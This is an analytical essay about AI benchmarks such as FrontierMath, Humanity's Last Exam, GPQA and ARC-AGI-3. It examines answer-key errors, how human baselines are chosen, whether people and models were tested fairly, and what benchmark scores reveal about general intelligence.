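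OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has access to much of it. In the first version, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them, along with 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the rest to check whether access gave OpenAI's models an advantage. In Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Neither difference is statistically significant. The results show no sign of an unfair advantage, but the 20 withheld problems in Tier 4 are too few to detect a small one.

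### What short answers leave out

All three tests require an answer that software can compare with a key. Otherwise, specialists would have to read every response from every model, and they might disagree about how to score it.

The rule excludes much expert work. Phan and colleagues did not accept proofs, requests for an explanation, questions about ethics, or questions that were open-ended or depended on subjective interpretation. A historian can be asked for the date of a treaty but not why it failed. The test also cannot show whether a chemist would choose a promising experiment or notice that a colleague's result looks suspicious.

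FrontierMath has the same limitation. Epoch AI's prompt asks the model to explain its reasoning, but only the final answer counts. A model could work out several small cases, spot a pattern and submit the next value without knowing why the pattern holds. A mathematician who did that would still need to prove the conjecture.

The essay *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* compares FrontierMath with mathematics competitions for students. Its author finds that contests with whole-number answers usually require different skills from contests that ask for proofs, and from a mathematician's work. In the AIME, an American school competition with whole-number answers, the main idea is almost always obvious to someone who has seen enough similar problems. That is less likely to be true of FrontierMath's hardest problems, which can occupy a researcher for days. But Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini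 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* describes the test's demands fairly narrowly, as deep background knowledge and precise computation.

Epoch AI has since added a separate collection of unsolved research questions, FrontierMath: Open Problems. These have no answer key. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, specialist mathematicians and purpose-built programs judge the solutions.

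### Errors in the answer keys

FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for scientists, ran the best-known audit of Humanity's Last Exam. It used human reviewers and AI analysis to check the official answers to chemistry and biology questions against the published literature. About 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading, as The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

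The organisers had audited the exam before publication. They asked students from leading American universities to solve 200 questions in full, removed or revised the kinds of question that caused problems, and then repeated the process with another 200. They estimated the final rate of expert disagreement at 15.4%. With a sample of 200, chance could move that figure by about five percentage points in either direction.

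In reply to FutureHouse, the organisers reported a new review in which several reviewers checked each biology, chemistry or health question. The disagreement rate was about 18%. It rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, when they counted a question as flawed if even one reviewer objected. They argue that a single reviewer can easily miss decisive evidence, such as a decades-old paper that supports the official answer. They also point out that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, while outside reviewers had looked for proof that the answer was correct.

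Both arguments are reasonable and explain part of the gap. The organisers also say that some answers come from contributors' own laboratory experience, which outsiders often cannot confirm from published work. This defence is weaker because, even if it is true, researchers who use the exam cannot tell an unpublished discovery from a mistake. And reviewers still dispute 18% of the answers by the lower figure.

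Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions. The team works at Alibaba, which also develops AI models. Outside specialists checked each question, answer and explanation. Several leading models attempted each question eight times, and the team compared their answers with the key. Alibaba's own experts then made the final decision. They approved 668 questions unchanged. If a question was flawed but fixable, two groups of specialists independently proposed corrections, and the experts settled on a final version. They revised 1,143 questions this way and left 689 undecided.

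Many of the revisions affect only the explanation, which plays no part in scoring, and others repair faulty notation, so 1,143 is not a count of incorrect official answers. The test results allow a better estimate of how many questions had their wording or answer changed. GPT-5.2's score rose by 10 percentage points on the full set of text-only questions and by 38 points on the changed ones. If the whole gain came from the changed questions, they make up about 26% of the set. Most of the other models' results give almost the same figure.

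One correction shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as an error. In speculative decoding, a draft model proposes the next words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question was what proportion the target should accept if both are the same model. The contributor answered slightly less than all, because computer chips can round the same calculation differently. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to all, which is what the mathematics implies. The contributor was describing real hardware, so either answer might have been justified if the question had been clearer.

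Correcting the test's errors raised scores for all seven models in the results table by about 8 to 12 percentage points but didn't change their order. Calibration also improved. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63% to 28%, so much of its apparent overconfidence there had come from flaws in the test.

GPQA has fewer known errors, at least in its Diamond subset. In the larger set from which the team selected Diamond, specialists agreed with the official answer 65% of the time, or 74% after the team discounted mistakes the specialists later recognised, so up to 26% of those questions could be flawed. LabIndex cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of Diamond's 198 questions, or roughly 16, may be invalid.

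That estimate now looks slightly high. If 8% of the questions had no defensible answer, a model that guessed on those and got the rest right would score about 94%, but the highest score listed by Artificial Analysis is 96.3%. Either fewer than 8% of the questions are invalid, or models can often pick the answer the writer intended.

GPQA's designers accept that some Diamond questions probably contain mistakes, but argue that a flawed test can still be very useful because a rising score shows that models have more of the knowledge the questions require. This defence is good while scores are low but much weaker near the top of the scale, where a few faulty questions can account for the whole difference between two models.

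FrontierMath had the most errors of the three relative to its size, although mathematical answers should be the easiest to settle. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and said it believed most of the flags were valid. After human reviewers checked the flags, Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, though that figure may include less serious errors.

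| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

Epoch AI repaired nearly all the faulty problems in Tiers 1 to 3, but it had to discard 7 of the 19 faulty ones in Tier 4. Tier 4 now has 41 private problems, each worth about 2.4 percentage points, so one remaining error could reverse the ranking of two models with close scores.

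An earlier correction fixed a public problem whose wording did not match its official answer. Several models had correctly answered the problem as written, giving a twelve-digit number, but received no credit. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records the correction but keeps the old scores because the public problems are only illustrations.

### Who can write and check such questions?

Few people can write these questions, so designers have had to offer more than ordinary wages. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam set aside $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. They also made everyone with an accepted question a co-author of the paper. These rewards attracted contributors from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries.

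Checking is harder to pay for than writing, because a reviewer needs much the same expertise as the writer and gets less recognition. Reading once through the 13,000 questions that the models failed would take more than 1,000 hours, even at five minutes each. A full check takes far longer. If an independent mathematician spent five hours on each of FrontierMath's original 350 problems, the full set would take 1,750 hours.

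Designers increasingly use AI models to find errors in tests meant for AI models. This saves time, but if the models make the same mistake as the question's writer, their answers will match the key and the error can survive. For this kind of reason, Zhai and colleagues treat the models' answers only as supporting evidence and leave final decisions to human experts. Each of their 689 undecided questions is now labeled with the kind of specialist it still needs.

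## Who are the humans behind "humans score 100%" and "expert level"?

GPQA's "expert" score, which models are compared with, is the accuracy of the specialists who checked its questions. Other tests choose people and combine their results differently. Four human baselines are common, and one ARC-AGI-3 game, sp80, shows how much they can differ. Twelve people played it, and two finished all six levels.

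A panel baseline counts an item as solved if at least one or two people in a small group solve it. By that standard, people score 100% on sp80. An average baseline counts everyone who tried, which gives 2 out of 12, or 17%. A third baseline is the median among people who succeeded. Only two people completed the last level of sp80, so under ARC Prize's rule the slower of them sets the human standard for that level. A specialist baseline is the accuracy of people trained in the item's own field. Expert-level tests depend on this baseline, but it doesn't apply to sp80 because nobody has studied a game invented for the test.

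### The ARC-AGI-3 players

ARC Prize describes the 458 people in its ARC-AGI-3 study as members of the general population with varied ages, incomes and education, but they were not a representative sample. (*ARC-AGI-3* gives the number as 486.) Each session lasted 90 minutes, and the organisers didn't mention AI to participants.

The foundation has released 342 plays of the 25 public games, with a table of how many people finished each game. Every game has at least two finishers. The table lists only individual games, but adding them up gives 145 complete solves in 342 plays, or about 42%. Without lp85, which only 15 of 54 players finished, the rate is 45%. All ten players finished r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players finished.

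Many of these failures came late in a game. The ten best players of bp35 all completed at least six of its nine levels. *ARC-AGI-3* counts 1,614 completed levels in 340 sessions on the public games, about 64% of the levels those players could have completed.

The RHAE score gives partial credit for unfinished games and deducts points for extra moves, so an average player's score needn't match either percentage. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, since its model had done badly on the test. But the replays are public, so other researchers can check the estimate.

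Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, explained in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that he wants to make a falsifiable claim that humans can do these problems and AI cannot, so AGI does not exist yet. The foundation prefers the panel figure because this argument only requires that some untrained people can finish each game. Requiring two people to finish it guards against a fluke. But games were included only if they met this requirement, so the figure would still be 100% if people had failed most of the 414 candidate games.

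Participants attempted only about nine of the collection's 135 games in a session, so the panel figure does not show that an ordinary person can finish the whole test. Push to Talk, however, wrote that many humans had scored 100% on the collection.

The forum user momom2 called the launch comparison, 100% for humans and under 1% for AI, "basically p-hacking", which means adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* made the milder point that people and machines were measured on different scales. This is correct, because the human figure was the share of games that a panel could finish and the AI figure was an RHAE score. The gap was still real. The average tester's RHAE score was 48% and the best model's at launch was 0.5%, although the two scores come from different sets of games.

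An independent study supports the foundation's narrower claim. For *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), Liu, Warrier and colleagues recruited players through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and asked them to think aloud. The dataset contains 144 successful plays by 64 people, covering all 25 public games. Because it includes only successes, it cannot provide an average.

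The median baseline leaves out failures too. ARC Prize wrote that GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than "the median tested human" on 96% of levels, but that median includes only the players who completed each level. In 15 of the public games, the median tester never completed the last level, so has no move count for it. Astra's lead over the median tester is therefore probably larger than the 96% suggests.

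Other tests include people who failed in their human baselines. *VISTA* (2026), a paper about a harness for puzzle games, reports that 106 people were recruited for a benchmark called AI GameStore, where 100 points is the median score of everyone who played a game. A score of 100 thus means roughly "as efficient as a typical successful player" on ARC-AGI-3, but "as good as a typical player" on AI GameStore.

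### The people behind ARC-AGI-2, GAIA and SimpleBench

Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people in San Diego for the ARC-AGI-2 study. No trait that participants reported, such as occupation, programming skill or mathematical background, had a clear statistical relationship with performance. This is good evidence that people need no special training to solve the puzzles.

At least two people solved every puzzle, so the panel baseline is again 100%. The foundation has given two figures for the average person, 60% and 66%. The 60% comes from ARC Prize's launch table of March 2025 and refers to the semi-private puzzles. Kamradt gave the 66% figure to Scientific American. Chollet and colleagues define it as the share of attempted test grids that people completed correctly, but don't say which puzzles it covers.

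The most likely explanation is that the 66% includes easier puzzles. Chollet and colleagues put the puzzles that most people solved easily into the public training set, and the semi-private set has none of them. Testing also continued until May 2025, after the launch table appeared. The paper also gives averages of 62% for all candidate grids, including those the team later rejected, and 75% when the results are grouped by puzzle. All four numbers describe much the same people, so anyone claiming that a model has passed "the average human" on ARC-AGI-2 needs to specify which average.

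GAIA's 92% is also an average, but it covers only questions that passed a check by two new annotators. Mialon and colleagues counted a question as valid if both annotators agreed with its author, or if one agreed and the other had made a mistake. At least one annotator was therefore right on every valid question, so the share of correct answers on those questions, reported as 92%, could not have been below 50%. Across all the draft questions, about 68% of the annotators' answers matched the author's. The 92% is still the fairer figure for the finished test, since many of the mismatches arose because the questions were ambiguous.

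Mialon and colleagues wanted AI to match the average person, but the people who wrote and checked GAIA's questions were better educated than average. All of them lived in the United States and had a degree, and 17% had a doctorate. *VISTA* reports that the human score on Baby Vision, a set of visual puzzles that includes mazes and tangled lines, also comes from educated people: 16 adults who all had at least a bachelor's degree. The tasks may well be easy for people without degrees, but these studies did not test that.

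SimpleBench's human average of 83.7% comes from only nine people. They are described as having unspecialised, high-school-level knowledge, which leaves open how the team found them. If one of them had scored 20 points lower, the average would have fallen by 2.2 points, to below Claude Fable's 81.9%.

### Specialists on GPQA

GPQA has the best human data of the expert-level tests. On the full set of questions, specialists in the right field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they later recognised. Skilled people from other fields scored 34% even with access to the web, compared with 25% for guessing. The 34% does not represent the general public, who would have less scientific training.

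On the Diamond subset, the specialists' accuracy rises to 81.3%. These are the same people's answers, but the team chose Diamond's questions partly because specialists had answered them correctly. The team also kept only questions that at most one of the three outsiders had answered correctly, so the outsiders' accuracy on Diamond can't exceed 33%. The gap between new specialists and new outsiders would probably be smaller.

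The 81.3% combines the scores of physicists answering physics questions, chemists answering chemistry questions and biologists answering biology questions, so no one person earned it. Suppose that each science made up a third of the test and that a physicist got 81% in physics but did no better than the outsiders in the other two. The physicist's total would be at most (81 + 33 + 33) / 3, or 49%. A model that scored 70% would be below "expert level" but well above any such expert.

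### Has anyone measured people on the harder tests?

The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam have not published a human score for it. Their audits measured how reliable the answer key is, not how many questions a person could answer unaided.

A single person would do very badly on this exam. Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote the 2,500 public questions, so the average contributor wrote two or three, about 0.1% of the exam. A contributor could also answer some other questions in the same field, but an expert on hummingbird anatomy has no advantage on a question about random movement in a network. "Expert level" therefore means the level of a committee with a suitable specialist for every question. This is in effect a panel baseline, like the 100% on ARC-AGI-3, except that only one panel member, the question's writer, needs to know each answer.

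FrontierMath has a measured human baseline, but it covers a small part of the test. In 2025, Epoch AI held a competition for about 40 people, a mixture of specialists and strong mathematics students. They worked in eight teams on 23 problems for four and a half hours and could use the internet. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and the teams combined solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one team solved. OpenAI's o4-mini solved about 22%.

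The competition did not include the research-level problems of Tier 4. It also gave each team of five only 22.5 person-hours for 23 problems, or about one hour per problem, while a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours. The 19% therefore reflects what teams solved under time pressure, not what the best specialist for each problem could do with enough time.

### How the choice of baseline can reverse a verdict

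| Test | Whose result | Human figure |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, public games | Panel: at least two people finish | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-3, public games | All recorded plays | 42% finished |
| ARC-AGI-3, public games | Average tester, RHAE | 48% (estimate) |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Panel: at least two people solve | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Average person | 60% |
| GAIA, valid questions | Average annotator | 92% |
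| SimpleBench | Average of nine people | 83.7% |
| GPQA, full set | Specialists in the field | 65% |
| GPQA, full set | Skilled outsiders | 34% |
| GPQA Diamond | Specialists in the field | 81.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | None published | – |
| FrontierMath, 23 problems | Average team | 19% |
| FrontierMath, 23 problems | At least one of eight teams | 35% |

The o4-mini result is a clear case of one score with two verdicts. The model was above human level if the baseline was the average team and below it if the baseline was all the teams together. ARC-AGI-1 produced a similar case. In ARC Prize's launch table for ARC-AGI-2, an early version of OpenAI's o3 has 75.7% on the older test, compared with 64.2% for the average person and 98% for a panel. (The model and the people solved different sets of puzzles.)

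GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, which is far below the 100% mark but above OpenAI's estimate for the average tester. This comparison is also rough, because Astra played the semi-private games and the estimate is for the public ones.

The appropriate baseline depends on the claim. A panel can show that people are able to do a task at all, which is what Kamradt's argument depends on. Judging whether a model would outperform a randomly chosen person requires the average score, including the people who gave up. A laboratory deciding whether a model can stand in for its chemist should compare the model with chemists on chemistry questions, because the combined score for all subjects could hide a weakness in chemistry.

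### Were the people and the machines tested fairly?

Even a well-chosen baseline can mislead if people and machines work under different conditions. In the ARC-AGI-3 study, participants received a fixed fee of $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they finished. A player who was stuck could often earn more by moving on to the next game. The foundation excluded a small number of participants who rushed through games in this way, which probably raised the human results. But others may have done the same less obviously. Participants had up to 30 minutes per game, yet the median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes. The 42% completion rate therefore partly reflects how long people were willing to persist, and a larger bonus might have raised it.

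The machines' budget was much larger, which accuracy figures alone do not show. ARC Prize puts the human cost at $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. Astra's run with the standard harness cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $475 each.

ARC-AGI-3 also sets different limits for people and machines. People have a 30-minute limit, which penalises those who are slow and careful. Models are cut off at five times the human number of moves, which penalises those that explore by trial and error.

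The test setup favours people in some ways. They see the game as a picture, while the model in OpenAI's tests received each frame as text. The official harness at the time also discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and summarise older material, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The human players could remember their earlier reasoning, so the lower score exaggerated the gap between the model and people.

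Other differences favour machines. In one experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own programs, and Astra built maze solvers and other tools for particular games. The human participants had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. In GAIA, people had the advantage because annotators could browse the web and open any file, while GPT-4 without plugins could not.

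The number of attempts matters most when the baseline is a panel. On ARC-AGI-2, a person and a model each get two guesses per test grid. Up to ten people tried each puzzle, so the panel had as many as 20 guesses at a grid, compared with two for one run of a model. The puzzle qualified if two people succeeded. The equivalent test for AI would pool the answers of several models, or of several runs of the same model.

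## What does each kind of score say about general intelligence, and what does it leave out?

Test scores need interpretation even when people and machines take the test under fair conditions. Two arguments connect these scores with general intelligence. One is that a system is not yet general if it fails at things almost anyone can do. The other is that a system that answers specialists' questions must be close to doing specialists' work.

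### Skill and the ability to gain it

The argument from easy tasks depends on a view of what intelligence is, and Chollet traces two views through the history of AI. In 1968 Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, defined AI as making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. A machine that plays chess well meets that definition. John McCarthy, another founder, was more interested in machines that could do tasks they had never seen and had not been prepared for. Psychologists make a similar distinction between crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skill a person already has, and fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems.

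Chollet agrees with McCarthy. He measures intelligence by how efficiently a system gains skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its priors (what it knows at the start), its experience (how much practice it gets) and the generalisation difficulty (how far the test differs from the practice).

Suppose two programs start with no knowledge of a board game. One practises for 20 games and the other for two million, and they then win equally often against the same opponent. They are equally skilled, but by Chollet's measure the program that needed 20 games is far more intelligent. Its result would be less impressive if its programmers had given it a list of strong opening moves, and more impressive if the test games used a larger board than the practice games.

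Chollet argues that skill at a task can demonstrate a machine's intelligence only if the task itself consists of learning a broad range of new skills. ARC is his attempt at such a task, and ARC-AGI-3 requires more kinds of learning than the earlier versions. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the player has to find information by acting, work out how the game behaves, choose a goal, and plan a route while correcting mistakes.

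ARC scores capture only part of the definition, though. The moves that ARC-AGI-3 counts are a form of experience, but none of the three versions counts what a system learned before the test began. Chollet foresaw this problem and wrote that nobody should use such a test on systems with more prior knowledge than it assumes. Testing a language model trained on much of the internet arguably breaks that rule. A failure is then more informative because the model had extra help, but a success is harder to interpret.

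Chollet doesn't claim his definition is the only correct one. He also accepts that performance on a task is the right measure when people only want the system to do that task. A hospital that needs software to read X-rays has little reason to care how many images the software learned from.

### Does failing easy tasks show that a system is not general?

The argument behind human-easy tests has three steps:

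1. A general system can learn to do whatever an ordinary person can learn to do.
2. This system fails, under fair conditions, at tasks that ordinary people can learn in minutes.
3. Therefore, this system is not yet general.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The premise about general systems is largely a definition. *ARC-AGI-3* describes AGI as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". That standard is so demanding that one clear failure is enough to show a system is not AGI.

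Applied strictly, however, the standard would exclude individual people. Testers finished only 42% of the recorded plays of ARC-AGI-3's public games, yet nobody concludes that those who failed lack general intelligence. A more workable standard is that a general system should do about as well as ordinary people over a large and varied set of tasks. One failure is then weak evidence, because a typical tester would probably fail any given game too. But if each play has a 58% chance of ending unfinished, the chance of failing ten in a row is 0.58¹⁰, or about 0.4%. The real chance is higher, because one weakness can cause several failures, but a system that fails nearly every game is still doing much worse than people.

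Some researchers object to using people as the standard. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring every kind of intelligence on one universal scale. Chollet replies that human intelligence is specialised, that any measure needs a defined range of tasks, and that tasks relevant to people are the only range anyone can currently assess. This is a good reason to start with people. But a machine that learns quickly could still fail tests based on those tasks because it lacks notions that people are born with, and Chollet accepts that it would be at a disadvantage.

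Fair test conditions are the hardest part to establish. A blind person cannot play ARC-AGI-3 on a screen, but that is not evidence about their intelligence. OpenAI complained that its model was similarly handicapped because the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move. According to The Decoder, the foundation replied that a standard setup, without provider-specific settings, allows fair comparisons.

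ARC Prize thinks a fair test gives every model the same setup, while OpenAI thinks its model should have the setup it was trained to use. Using the same setup makes sense for ranking models. But if the claim is that a system cannot do something, the setup in which it does best matters more, because a success there refutes the claim. In July 2026, OpenAI's correction weakened the argument but did not refute it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score roughly tripled but stayed below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester.

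### Does answering expert questions show that a system can do expert work?

The argument from expert-level tests has a similar structure:

1. Expert questions require deep knowledge and reasoning.
2. A system that answers them therefore has deep knowledge and reasoning.
3. Therefore, this system is close to doing human intellectual work.

Individual questions often require only knowledge or only reasoning. The GPQA question about quantum states mainly tests knowledge, and the Humanity's Last Exam question about counters on a network mainly tests reasoning. Models can also find shortcuts, as GPT-5.4 Pro apparently did on FrontierMath. A high score over hundreds of questions is good evidence of broad knowledge, but it doesn't show how much the model reasoned to get that score.

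Correct answers are better evidence of the underlying ability in a person than in a machine. Someone who can answer graduate-level chemistry questions has usually studied for years, and can probably also explain a reaction, notice an implausible result and learn a related topic. Exams for people rely on these abilities going together, but a machine may be able to answer the questions without having the other abilities. Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure.

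A strong reply to this doubt is that if the questions are original and private, a model cannot have memorised the answers, so one that gets most of them right must be applying what it learned to new cases. The model may have needed far more training than a person would, which matters for Chollet's definition but not for a chemist who wants a correct answer.

The largest gap is between answering exam questions and doing research. Before a question reaches an exam, someone has chosen the problem, made it precise and established that it has an answer. Researchers do much of that themselves, and they also decide when to abandon an idea. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, David Owen (2026) answered "no", based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

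In mathematics, however, the inference has held up well. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which says that every network that stays connected when any single link is cut has a set of loops that together use each link exactly twice. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Hamza Faisal (2026) also mentions the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. Both are research results that mathematicians had sought for decades. But research resembles an exam most in mathematics, because the problem is stated exactly and others can check the solution. Success there is weaker evidence about work that has neither feature.

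### What the four combinations of results show

A result should change someone's mind only if a general system and a narrow one would produce it at different rates. The calculation is:

odds that the system is general after the test = odds before × (chance of the result if general / chance of the result if narrow)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a general system passes a human-easy test 90% of the time and a narrow system passes it 20% of the time. If we start with even odds that a system is general, a failure lowers those odds to 1 to 8 (0.1/0.8). A pass raises them to 4.5 to 1 (0.9/0.2), which still leaves an 18% chance that the system is narrow.

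Failing an expert-level test barely changes the odds that a system is general. If "general" means as capable as an ordinary person, a general system might fail Humanity's Last Exam 99% of the time and a narrow one 95%. Starting from even odds, a failure moves the odds that the system is general to 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04 to 1.

| Expert-level test | Human-easy test | Example | Reasonable conclusion |
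|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved a famous conjecture but scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 | Valuable specialist ability, but not general if the test was fair |
| Fail | Pass | Most people | No specialist training; nothing against generality |
| Fail | Fail | A chess program | Not general, though it may excel at one task |
| Pass | Pass | The leading models of late 2026 | Neither test finds a gap, but others may |

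A narrow program with no specialist knowledge can also do fairly well on a human-easy test. *ARC Prize 2025* describes the Tiny Recursive Model, which scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 with only 7 million parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns. CompressARC, which has 76,000 parameters and trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve, scored 20%. Neither program can hold a conversation. A person who fails a chemistry exam could still learn chemistry, but these networks can't learn anything outside their puzzle format, and a puzzle score doesn't measure that difference.

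Passing one human-easy test doesn't guarantee passing the next. On ARC Prize's results page, Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, even though all three tests rely on core knowledge. People's average fell much less when the format changed, from 60% on ARC-AGI-2 to perhaps 48% on ARC-AGI-3.

ARC Prize therefore has grounds for its view that a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. It says it made this clear when it launched ARC-AGI-3 and repeated it after GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. Critics might see this as an example of what the writer Pamela McCorduck called the AI effect, in which people decide that a machine wasn't really thinking whenever it does something impressive. Chollet answers that the effect comes from confusing a process with its product, and that the intelligence behind a chess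 program, for example, belongs to the people who wrote it.

That answer works for chess but less well for ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation designed to measure the process of learning. A better defence is that no single format can represent everything people learn to do. But this makes success hard to define, because whether test designers can still find a task that is easy for people and hard for machines depends partly on how inventive and persistent they are.

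### What each kind of test is good for

An expert-level test can be useful even if its score is a poor measure of general intelligence. A laboratory that wants help with chemistry needs to know whether a model understands chemistry, and the model's skill at puzzle games is mostly irrelevant.

A model with a specialist's knowledge could help someone make a poison or a pathogen even if it isn't generally intelligent. Tests that are easy for people wouldn't reveal this, because their designers leave out specialist knowledge. A low score on relevant expert questions is somewhat reassuring. A high score doesn't show that a novice with the model's help could obtain the materials or carry out the laboratory work, but it is a reason to investigate further.

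Expert-level tests also help researchers study how to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. If a model recommends a treatment or offers a proof that its user can't follow, the user needs a way to tell whether it is right. David Rein and his colleagues designed GPQA partly for research on this problem. An experimenter can give a GPQA question to someone from another field, who can't find the answer alone, and let two AI models argue for different options. The experimenter can then check the person's choice against the specialists' answer key to see whether the arguments helped. A test that is easy for people wouldn't work here because the person would already know the answer.

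Tests that are easy for people are also easier for the public to scrutinize. Anyone can watch a replay of an ARC-AGI-3 game and see, without expert help, that a model keeps walking into the same wall. These failures also matter in everyday use, because people who see a system do something difficult tend to assume it can do something simple.

Human-easy tests can also reveal a missing ability that exam scores don't. Until 2024, developers improved language models mainly by making them larger and training them on more text. Exam scores rose, but *ARC-AGI-3* reports that models without a separate reasoning phase continued to do poorly on ARC-AGI-1. Performance improved when models began to reason at length before answering. The foundation says ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark at the time to identify this change precisely. It is praising its own test, but low scores on the puzzles did show that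 models lacked something while their exam results suggested steady progress.

### Training on look-alike tasks

Both arguments leave out the possibility that a system has practised on close copies of the test. In the odds calculation, a narrow system had a 20% chance of passing a human-easy test. If practice on similar puzzles raises that to 80%, a pass moves even odds that the system is general only to 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1 to 1.

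Some developers practise this way openly. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that the winning entry in that year's competition used a lot of artificially generated training data. The foundation accepts this in its competition but tries to discount it when it tests commercial models, because it wants to know how they handle something new.

Its best-known evidence that a commercial model had absorbed the ARC format is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code. The prompt did not mention ARC or colours, and the code is arbitrary, so the model probably didn't guess it. Picking two different colours at random from ARC's ten for the numbers 3 and 6 would match both one time in 90.

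The model had almost certainly learned the colour code from its training data, but it could have done so without practising on generated puzzles. ARC's public puzzles have been online since 2019, and a model trained on text and code from the web could have learned the code there. *ARC Prize 2025* says the foundation cannot tell whether the exposure was accidental or intentional, or how much it raised scores. Testers could learn more by giving the model the same puzzles with the numbers shuffled, or in an unfamiliar notation, and measuring how far its score falls.

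People can also prepare a system by writing a harness to suit the test. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games and then tried them on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35. The foundation concludes that such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games, but its example is mixed, because tr87 was not among the three games it lists as the researchers' practice set.

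Training a model on questions similar to those in a test weakens the case for human-easy tests more than the case for expert tests, because human-easy tests are meant to measure how well a system copes without practice. A model that practises on thousands of chemistry problems may learn a good deal of chemistry, as a student does from past papers. But it may also learn the habits of people who write exam questions, such as which wrong options they tend to include. Its score will then overstate how well it handles a chemist's problem that doesn't come as a clearly defined question.

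### Is AI reasoning tied to what a model already knows?

Drawing on cases like Gemini 3's, the foundation argues more broadly in *ARC-AGI-3* that current models reason well only in fields where their training gave them enough knowledge and where they can get exact feedback on whether an answer is right. Programming meets both conditions, with tests providing the feedback. As support, *ARC Prize 2025* cites AI's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and its perfect score at that year's ICPC, a programming contest for university students. The foundation says human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in this way.

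That contrast is overstated. Skilled people from other fields did far worse than specialists on GPQA, so their reasoning depended on what they knew. A more defensible claim is that people can quickly learn what they need in an unfamiliar setting, at least one as simple as a puzzle game.

The launch results for ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 fitted the foundation's view. By November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% on games the models had not seen and played without instructions. ARC Prize also reports that Astra took an average of 51.7% fewer moves per level than the human baseline, though the foundation had expected machines to keep needing more moves than people even when they solved a game.

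Defenders of the foundation's view could say that developers have made puzzle games part of what their models know. The games give exact feedback, and developers have 25 public examples to imitate. In its account of Astra, ARC Prize doesn't say whether OpenAI trained the model on similar games. But the private games differ from the public ones by design, and better training can't explain why Astra did so much better with one harness than with the other. Some of what had looked like an inability to reason in new settings was a lack of memory.

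The strong claim that models can't reason outside familiar fields no longer fits the evidence. The weaker claim that they do best with plenty of knowledge and feedback may well be true, but it is hard to test, because a defender can respond to any success by saying that the training must have covered the field. A proper test would require deciding in advance how to measure a task's distance from a model's training.

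### What both kinds leave out

The hardest FrontierMath problems take a specialist several days, and no other test discussed here has tasks nearly that long. Many projects last for months, and a system that does well on short tasks may still fail at long ones. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will complete a ten-step task about 90% of the time but a 500-step project less than 1% of the time. People manage long projects because they notice and fix their errors, and neither kind of test measures how well a system keeps doing that over months.

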